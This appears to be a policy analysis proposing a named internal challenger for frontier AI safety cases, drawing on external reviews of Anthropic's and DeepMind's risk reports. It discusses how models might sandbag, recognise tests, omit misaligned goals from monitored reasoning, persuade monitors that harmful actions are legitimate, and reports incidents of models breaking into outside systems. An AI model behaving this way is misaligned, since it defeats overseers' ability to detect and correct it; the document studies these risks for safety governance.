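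The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest to the proposed rule. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board or another independent body that the company assesses and reduces risk adequately. They also promise to let staff challenge decisions about risk and, in many cases, to use independent outside evaluators. For each model, they must explain why the risks are acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold. This requirement matches the wording in OpenAI's framework.

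The assurance role has two of the right features, a designated holder and a way to report to the board. But internal auditors normally check whether a process works, and the code does not require this person to look for evidence against each release. A company could add that duty without creating a new post. OpenAI names the directors of its Irish subsidiary as responsible for oversight under the code, but its public framework names nobody in the assurance role. The framework summarizes a longer document that OpenAI keeps for EU purposes, which may name someone.

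### From written rules to practice

A company can do more than its rules require, as Anthropic does with its Stress-Testing team. Other companies may have equally determined critics whom no public document mentions. The absence of a rule is therefore weak evidence that nobody challenges a release, but better evidence that nobody is required to and that outsiders would not know if the practice stopped.

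Rules can also fail to protect the people who use them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that staff had previously been free to raise concerns and disagree openly. They feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do so.

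The dispute mainly concerned their contacts with outsiders and their handling of information, not an objection to a release. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within the company's norms, some of which it was still developing. Their account is contested, but their complaint about unclear rules is relevant to a challenger, who has to ask awkward questions, see sensitive material and perhaps consult outside experts. If permission to do these things rests only on custom, the challenger cannot be sure it will last.

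A company can also change the standard a challenger is applying. In May and July 2026 Anthropic revised its thresholds for biological weapons and for automated research. It said the July change responded to problems in defining the threshold, and it had earlier found such levels far more ambiguous than it expected. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but expects them to find a way around any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A challenger who showed that a model had crossed a threshold might therefore win the argument and then see the company change it. Recording the standard at the start of the review and requiring a separate explanation for any later change would help.

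A written procedure also cannot guarantee that a search is good enough. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. A challenger might have thought of that exercise earlier, but only with enough time and expertise to look beyond the company's existing tests.

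## What reviews of published safety cases and risk reports have found

Reviewers of AI developers' safety arguments have usually agreed that the risk was low while finding serious faults in the reasoning, and they have sometimes found factual errors too. The models were already in use, so these reviews can show what someone assigned to look for disconfirming evidence might find, but not whether the findings would stop a release. Most of the reviews concern Anthropic, which has let outsiders criticise several of its reports in public. A company that does this may be more careful than its competitors, or its mistakes may just be easier to see.

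### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 makes too many mistakes on long, complex tasks to carry out an elaborate plan, that it cannot reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. They then assessed nine specific routes to catastrophe, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors.

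In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author said that the internal reviewers, Ziegler and Hubinger's Alignment Stress-Testing team, had all the information the writers had, checked their facts and did their own analysis of many results. The reviewers disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from 20 August to late October 2025. According to the review, METR received the unredacted report, samples from Anthropic's earlier tests of the model's behaviour and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm.

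One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The error apparently came from a miscommunication inside the company. Anthropic rewrote parts of the report, and Bowman and colleagues say the exercise also led to changes in training meant to keep the model's reasoning easier to monitor.

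This is probably the best published example of what a named challenger could achieve. METR picked out an assumption the argument depended on and did not settle for a brief assurance, which required no special technique. But METR could not have found the answer alone, because only Anthropic's staff could check how they had trained the model. Someone inside the company could have asked the same question before Anthropic released Opus 4 in May.

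METR had less success in checking the company's other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack, but METR had spoken to only one by the time it finished. That person's account broadly matched the company's, but one volunteer's account is weak confirmation. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

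Anthropic's revisions dealt with many of METR's objections. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR did not think any of these affected the main conclusion.

Two of the significant issues concern what Opus 4 might leave out of its writing. METR thought the model might have learned not to write about misaligned goals, without ever having to reason about hiding them. Opus 4 might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and behave well for that reason. Either possibility makes the reassuring test results weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. The remaining issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of some kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed with Anthropic about the risk, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and experience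 with earlier models made such hidden scheming seem unlikely.

Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. In one of its minor objections, METR said this was barely evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still capable. METR also wanted the report to identify its critical evidence, meaning the findings that would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong.

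The internal team and METR reached the same verdict, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because METR received a draft of the internal review soon after it started work. A company that uses both an internal challenger and outside reviewers could have each write a first assessment before seeing the other's. The lead author describes the internal team's disagreements as about framing and METR's as about details. One of those details was the training error, which Anthropic investigated only after an outsider pressed it to, although the internal team had access to the same information.

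### METR's reviews in 2026

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its full review (2026). METR again agreed that the risk was very low but doubted Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, because the model might recognise them as tests. This time it also cited some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. This is stronger evidence against the tests than a theoretical concern, although tests that miss minor misbehaviour can still catch serious misbehaviour.

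Anthropic had known since the pilot about the objection that models can recognise tests, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists it as a limitation. A developer that keeps its argument after hearing the same objection repeatedly might be dismissing it too easily. But the objection may also be hard to answer, because nobody has a reliable way to stop models from recognising tests.

The May review concerned the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought this survey was almost useless as evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. One person left a question blank, and Anthropic counted this as a "no" in its summary.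 METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before it automated the whole process.

METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested the model could not do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. METR also prepared an updated review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

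Someone who only asked whether the conclusion was plausible would have approved this report, and would have been right about Opus 4.6. But some of the evidence for that conclusion became available only after the release. A challenger working before the release, with only the survey and similar material, should have reported that Anthropic had not yet made its case. The same poor argument might also be reused for a later model that can do the research.

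Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, were harsher about the August report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in mid-July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on a single document, the internal version of the report.

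Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes the reviewers' main objections. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to judge whether its models could evade the company's monitoring. The benchmark left out some ways of doing so, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, so a good result was not evidence that models couldn't use them. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. The incidents also included a kind of misalignment that Anthropic had argued in its report was unlikely.

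The private version of the report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that models were more likely to sabotage safety research than the public evidence suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker than it suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted points and have people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps. They also wanted Anthropic to consider how a model might corrupt the company's decisions about safety. A challenger who saw only the public version would have missed some of the best reasons for concern.

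METR had much more access for its November review of another part of the August report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But it thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and that the report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. According to The Next Web, Anthropic held in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

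METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase.

The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, because they describe different months and the speed of research is not the same as the speed at which models improve. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. This looks more like honest disagreement than an obvious mistake. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, but this did not concede METR's point about July, since the announcement mainly concerned future models.

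### A risk rating that Anthropic withdrew

Reviewers with extensive access can still endorse an unsound conclusion. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the February report's section on chemical and biological weapons. According to Akinai, it received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. In July, SecureBio agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very small but not negligible risk of helping someone make a known weapon, and a low but quite uncertain risk for new kinds of weapon.

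In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. From May 2025 until April 2026, it had run models without their bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody reviewed the conversations at the time. Anthropic admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

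Anthropic later had a model scan everything the contractors had written, and staff read 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

An argument that relies on a filter also depends on the claim that nobody can use the model without it. A challenger could have tested that claim by asking for a list of everyone with unfiltered access. SecureBio was reviewing a report that left out the platforms, and someone who works through a developer's argument can easily miss what it omits, however many questions they ask. So a challenger should probably write their own list of dangers before reading the company's.

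### Claude's objections to the August report

In its 24-minute review of the August draft, Claude called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful to what Anthropic knew, but objected that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some of Anthropic's tests had leaked into the training data, which makes passing them weaker evidence of safety.

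Claude also thought that Anthropic should have published a version of an incident it had fully redacted, because the incident was among the most informative about the model's alignment. METR, which had no stake in how Claude models looked, similarly recommended in October that some redacted points be restored.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and accepted that most of them deserved a more detailed response, had there been more time. It then published the report with the criticisms attached. The company had seen the problem but run out of time, so haste explains this case better than confirmation bias does.

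Claude's verdict that the section was largely faithful is compatible with METR's verdict that the report was far from adequate. Claude was asked whether the report matched what the company knew, while METR considered whether that knowledge was enough. A challenger who only compares a safety case with internal records could approve an honest account of inadequate evidence.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

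The April 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case on scheming was based on far less access than METR usually gets. Its six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers do not share. To cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic understanding of its own circumstances (situational awareness). DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

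*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges the first step of DeepMind's argument, which was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system made a bad change without needing stealth, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

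CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss does not meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Both events were accidents, while a scheming model would have to cause harm on purpose. But a harmful change that looks like an ordinary mistake might need little stealth to get through, so the examples still undermine DeepMind's claim as written. DeepMind could respond by narrowing the claim or describing the controls that would stop such a change.

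The reviewers also considered whether the tasks represented the relevant ability, whether Gemini had clearly done badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. They judged the evidence moderate for the narrow claim that Gemini did not show top human stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but weak for the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Their grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern, and the safety case needed the broader claim for both abilities.

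They then wrote three counter-cases:

- **The tests.** DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The tests also overlapped, so there was less independent evidence than their number suggested.
- **Human oversight.** DeepMind had not specified what the oversight consisted of. An AI can work faster than a human employee and produce more than people can check, and its copies may all make the same mistake.
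- **The organisation.** Tests of a model are not enough without evidence that the company has sound procedures for building and running it.

The number of objections is not very informative. The reviewers set out to show the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, and people with that aim will find something wrong with almost any safety case. The complaint about the organisation would apply to any developer that relied on testing alone. The reviewers also criticised DeepMind for not following the notation of a framework that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. The CrowdStrike example is more useful because anyone can check it.

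It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or written it as research. If it was research, its lack of a full hazard analysis does not show that DeepMind released Gemini without one. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, including some of the objections to it, and attributed many of the gaps to the state of the field.

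These reviewers had more freedom than METR but less information. They could question the theory behind the case and its vague definition of severe harm, but they could not have discovered a mistake like the one about Opus 4's training. A challenger inside a company could question the theory and also find such mistakes, if the company allowed several months for the work and did not limit it to checking details.

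### Whether METR is independent

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments, so much of this evidence depends on its judgement. The pilot report's lead author called METR an independent nonprofit with no financial relationship to Anthropic. Akinai reports that Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they own no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it for money or operations. By that standard, METR seems more independent than Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic is paying directly to evaluate its models.

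The dispute is about whether financial separation is enough. METR depends on developers for access, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to hold back criticism. Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. It checked the 2025 review for confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement, and it could have vetoed the October 2026 review or redacted any part of it. METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing from either review and that no conclusion changed. However, an unused veto can still influence a review if reviewers soften a criticism before they submit it.

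METR also agreed with Anthropic's view of the overall risk every time:

| METR's review | Level of risk | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2025:** sabotage by Opus 4 | Agreed | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| **March 2026:** sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Tests may miss misbehaviour |
| **May 2026:** automated research | Agreed, because of other evidence | Inadequate |
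| **October 2026:** misalignment | Agreed, mainly because of the models' limited abilities | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| **November 2026:** automated research | Agreed | Understated the acceleration |

An impartial reviewer would also have agreed all five times if the risk really was low, so the agreements alone do not show that METR was biased. Its criticisms are better evidence of whether it was impartial, because a reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published the mistake in the survey or the verdict of October 2026. However, METR's objections became more serious while its view of the risk stayed the same. Even financially independent reviewers may come to expect the next low rating to be correct after accepting several.

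In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra argues that outsiders could then judge the evaluators, and that companies would find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. The November assessment fell short of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

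### Confirmation bias or something else?

In August 2026, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic discovered another mistake. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests had found three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, but had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had used a quick search by AI agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents soon. After discovering the mistake, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

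This mistake made the models look safer than they were. So did the wrong answer about Opus 4's training, the blank survey response and the missing contractor platforms. If mistakes were equally likely to make the models look safer or less safe, the chance of all four making them look safer would be one in sixteen, which seems to point to bias.

But reviewers of a safety argument look mainly for overconfidence, so they are less likely to report a mistake that made a model look dangerous. A careless search also tends to be reassuring even if nobody prefers that result, because a company can more easily claim that it found few or no problems if it looks in fewer places. Haste could therefore explain most of these mistakes. The survey response is different, because someone in a hurry could just as easily have counted the blank as a "yes", but one blank answer is very little evidence.

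Some of Anthropic's decisions suggest that not everyone there was simply looking for reasons to be reassured. In August it raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". According to Claude's review, senior staff had argued on both sides.

Mowshowitz thinks the August report repeatedly concedes an objection and then reaches the same conclusion as if it had not. That pattern would fit confirmation bias better, but a valid objection can also be too small to change a rating, especially when the scale has only a few steps. METR's suggestion in the pilot would help distinguish bias from a reasonable decision to keep the rating. If the writers had recorded in advance which findings would change the rating, keeping it after such a finding would be harder to justify.

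The clearest sign of confirmation bias would be that the same people examine unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones of similar quality. A company could check its own records for this by counting how often staff reran a test after each kind of result. It could then recheck a random sample of both kinds. If the welcome results contained many more mistakes, staff had probably accepted them too quickly.

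An experiment would better distinguish between the explanations. The company could make two versions of an old safety case, with the same planted errors, that differ only in whether the test results are reassuring or alarming. Each reviewer would receive one version at random, with the same time and access to information. If reviewers found fewer errors in the reassuring version, as the orthopaedic reviewers did with the positive trial, neither haste nor limited access could explain the difference.

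Incentives could still explain the gap, because a reviewer might notice an error and keep quiet about it. To check, the company could have an outside researcher collect the answers anonymously and reward reviewers for each error they found. If the gap disappeared, reviewers had probably been seeing the errors, and the company would need to make it safer to report them. If the gap remained, they were probably missing the errors, which is the problem a named challenger is meant to solve.

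## What a rule requiring a named person would have to specify

A rule that only required companies to name someone to look for disconfirming evidence would be easy to satisfy without a serious search. A company could pick a junior colleague of the safety case's author and hand over the finished draft the day before release. Whether the rule did any good would depend on who does the job, when they start, what they can see and what happens when they object.

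### Who does the job

One person should be responsible for the search, but can rarely do all of it alone. A safety case may involve chemistry, cybersecurity and the details of a model's training, and hardly anyone is an expert in all three. The DeepMind reviewers had different backgrounds, and two of them each looked for faults in one half of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The rule could require a lead challenger who signs the findings and can recruit a few specialists. Without a lead, each team member can assume that someone else is checking the difficult parts.

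The company should first look for a qualified employee who already has doubts, because sincere dissent did better than assigned dissent in experiments on groups. But executives may expect a known sceptic to object to everything. It would help if the challenger recorded, before starting, how likely they thought the model was to be unsafe. A sceptic whose estimate falls from 40% to 5% after a serious search is more reassuring than an enthusiast whose estimate was 5% all along.

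A permanent challenger learns where the company keeps its records and which past assurances proved wrong, but has to get on with the same executives for years. A single term of two or three years, with some overlap between successive challengers, would keep most of that experience and remove the need to please anyone to win reappointment.

The harder choice is whether the named person should be an insider or an outsider. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, argues that decisions that risk disaster should at least involve people without a conflict of interest. He thinks people who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. That would rule out much of a company's safety staff, however good their intentions. Cotra points out that outside scientists could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much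 less than employees from faster progress.

Outsiders depend on insiders for facts, as METR did when it asked how Opus 4 was trained. The best arrangement is probably a challenger inside the company who did not help build the model or write its safety case, plus an outside reviewer who receives the challenger's report. During the challenger's term, the company could pay them in cash instead of new shares, although shares from earlier years would still be a conflict of interest.

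### Internal audit as a home for the challenger

An internal audit team checks how well a company manages its risks, and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. Listed companies and banks usually have one. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) found no public sign that the leading AI developers had such a team, and proposed that they set one up.

Some of the auditing work Schuett describes is close to a challenger's. Auditors would examine how the company decides which evaluations to run, in case it has overlooked a danger. They would also attend discussions of the results and dispute biased interpretations, because researchers who want to release a model may play down a worrying result without realising it. An engineer whose boss threatened to fire them for raising a concern could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board.

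Schuett also acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, that the work depends heavily on the individuals who do it, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of the company's governance. It rates audits of the model as the most expensive, the most disruptive to a launch and the quickest to go out of date, and governance audits as the best on all three counts. An audit team that wanted to save money and avoid quarrels would therefore tend to check governance, for example whether the right committees had met. Those checks would not reveal gaps in testing, such as a filter that nobody had tested in Portuguese.

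Internal audit could still be a good reporting line for the challenger if the rule also required an investigation of each model before release. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, and an in-house lead challenger could also work with outside specialists.

### Starting early, with enough access

The challenger should start before the safety team chooses its evaluations, while an objection can still change the plan. But a challenger who helps plan the tests may feel responsible for them and become less willing to criticise them. To avoid this, the challenger could independently write a list of dangers for the safety team and leave the team to design the tests.

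*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that outside reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, then compare their analysis with the developer's. Ideally, they should also decide which parts of the safety case are weakest before reading which parts the developer considers weakest.

The challenger needs training records, raw test results, permission to interview anyone and, just as important, computing power for new tests. The rule should set the computing budget in advance, perhaps as a share of what the company spends on its own evaluations, because a challenger who has to ask the launch team for every test will probably ask for fewer. Cotra thinks outside investigators should focus mainly on producing new evidence about risk and less on proving or disproving the claims in a safety case. This is good advice for an insider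 too, since the most important danger may be missing from the safety case.

Companies will worry about leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting how long auditors have access to sensitive material, or letting them examine it only in a secure environment. Either is better than giving auditors a summary written by the people under review.

### What the challenger writes, and who answers

Every search should end in a short report that lists the dangers the challenger considered, the tests they ran, the tests they wanted but could not run, and their own estimate of the risk. The rule should require a full counter-case only when the challenger thinks the release should wait. Writing a counter-case helped the DeepMind reviewers turn separate doubts into arguments, but it is more work than a short report. If the challenger had to write one even for models that seemed safe, executives would learn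 to skim them.

The rule would have to specify how much power the named person has over a release. A right to be heard is too weak if the people listening want to launch. Saunders was uncomfortable that OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework made the chief executive the main decision-maker, with the power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. A veto would go too far because it could block a safe release, and a company that feared this might appoint someone timid.

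A limited power to delay seems best. The challenger could postpone a release once, for up to three weeks, by specifying a test that would help settle the doubt. Executives could then release the model over the challenger's objection, but would have to explain their decision to the board in writing.

The executive who signs the release should answer the challenger's objections, because that person accepts the risk on the company's behalf. The safety team can help draft the answers. If the challenger objects that banned users could open new accounts, a trial in which fifty banned testers tried to return and all failed would be a much better answer than "We consider this unlikely", which would not refute the objection.

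The company should keep the objection, in the challenger's own words, in the same file as the safety case and the executive's answer. The board and any outside reviewers should receive all three. The DeepMind reviewers recommend a no-blame culture and think the organisation should count as the author of a safety case. This might make criticism feel less like an attack on the colleague who wrote the draft.

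### Objections to the rule

Executives may feel more comfortable approving a weak safety case because someone has formally challenged it. *Defeater Cards* warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, superficial objections that can make a case look more rigorous than it is. A challenger could produce these unintentionally, and no wording of the rule can fully prevent that. But a company can count how often a challenge has led to a new test, a narrower claim or a stronger safeguard. If none of these has happened in ten releases, either the safety cases are excellent or the challenge has become a formality. The company could find out which by secretly planting a flaw in a draft and seeing whether the challenger notices.

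The job could also damage the challenger's career, since the challenger delays launches that colleagues have worked on for months. Saunders says OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of vested shares unless they agreed not to criticise the company. It could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and used such an agreement to stop them from speaking to the public or the government. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo these arrangements.

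The rule could allow only the board to remove a challenger, guarantee them a comparable job afterwards, and forbid agreements that restrict what they may tell regulators. Colleagues might still hold a grudge, but someone close to retirement or on loan from another organisation would have less to fear.

A company's lawyers will probably dislike the written record. If the company releases a model despite a signed warning that proves correct, the record will help anyone who sues. Staff might then raise doubts only in conversation, or word them so mildly that nobody acts. The best reply is that a company that recorded an objection, tested it and gave a reasonable answer is easier to defend than one that never looked. Legislators could also protect some of these records, as American law protects certain reports about medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. Protection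 would encourage frankness but make it harder for victims to prove what the company knew.

Delay is a drawback, but it should usually be much shorter than the search, because a challenger who starts early can work while development continues. The DeepMind reviewers needed so long partly because they had to reconstruct material that DeepMind had not published. They write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found early, and asked for what was missing.

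Schuett argues that a delay may even be in the developer's interest, and cites Google's parent company, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But that was an embarrassing product error rather than a safety failure, and a company that delays a release to prevent a disaster may get little credit for it while a rival takes its customers.

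### How much a challenger could help

To see what the benefit depends on, suppose companies write 1,000 safety cases, and 100 of them have a flaw serious enough that the model should not be released. Ordinary review catches 40 of these, and the companies approve the other 960 cases, including the 60 flawed ones that review missed.

The table compares two possible challengers, each of whom would see only the cases that ordinary review would approve. One catches 30% of the remaining flaws, while the other has the same blind spots as the reviewers and catches only 10%. Both are assumed to object wrongly to 5% of the sound cases, which the companies approve after a delay.

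| | No challenger | Catches 30% | Catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed cases the challenger catches | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| Flawed cases approved | 60 | 42 | 54 |
| Share of approved cases that are flawed | 6.3% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| False alarms | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms per flaw caught | – | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The challenger should have different training from the reviewers. To use an invented figure, someone with the same training might catch 40% of all flaws when working alone and still add almost nothing, because the reviewers would already have caught most of them.

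If each false alarm delays a release by two weeks, the better challenger causes five weeks of unnecessary delay for every flaw caught, and the worse one causes fifteen. Five weeks is a short delay for preventing a flaw that could contribute to mass deaths, but a long one for preventing a minor embarrassment. The rule should therefore let the challenger delay a release only over a risk of severe harm.

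The calculation can also be used to assess the objection that other people will stop looking once the search is somebody's job. With the better challenger, reviewers would have to catch only about 14 flaws, down from 40, before the companies approved as many flawed cases as they did without a challenger. With the worse one, this would happen if reviewers caught 33. A weak challenger could easily do more harm than good. To guard against this, companies could have reviewers submit their findings before seeing the challenger's, and keep a record of what each person found.

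### An AI model as the challenger

Asking an AI model to look for flaws costs very little. In an early attempt, *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one for equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one for a drone's battery. They compared its objections with 123 from human analysts. The model fully matched more than half of the 123 and completely missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five plausible objections to the battery case that the analysts had overlooked, including that the drone might have to keep dodging birds. It struggled with objections that questioned an unstated assumption.

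Researchers have since tried using models to review whole safety cases, as in *LLMs as Judges* (2025), but tests on scientific papers are more informative. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covered eight scientific fields, and its best result was almost the same, at 71.6%.

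The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper. One paper no longer stated that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged this. A safety case that doesn't mention an untested language has the same kind of gap. Newer models may detect more omissions, but for now a human challenger should list dangers before consulting a model.

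Someone also has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check. In *PRISM* (2026), another test of AI peer review, one system found 64% of the known critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws that system raised were invalid, as were at least 16.2% of those raised by another system.

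People may find the sorting difficult too. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined two experts' ratings of 171 AI-generated defeaters. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement never exceeded 0.442, and it was −0.024 for the reasons given for defeaters in a car's safety case. A company should therefore test an important objection instead of asking a colleague whether it sounds right.

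A model may also be too lenient when it reviews the safety case for itself or a closely related model, as Claude did for Anthropic's August report. The evidence for this bias is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models tended to give higher scores to answers from their own families, and *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency of this kind in judgements about child safety. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own writing.

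Shared blind spots are a more serious concern because they don't require favouritism. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

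Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. If k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on a language task, so their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

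Litvak found that combining systems helped a lot, but that study combined them differently. Kohli had the models vote, so a correct minority lost, whereas Litvak counted an error as found if any system noticed it. A company should take Litvak's approach, using models from several developers and investigating any serious objection, even if only one model raises it. It should not treat unanimous approval as strong evidence of safety. To avoid sending confidential material to a competitor, it could run other developers' openly available models on its own computers.

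### A trial with planted flaws

A company could hardly learn from its own releases whether the rule was working. At four releases a year, the better challenger in the table would catch a serious flaw about once every 14 years and raise a false alarm every five or six years. Colleagues might decide the job was pointless even if the challenger was doing it well.

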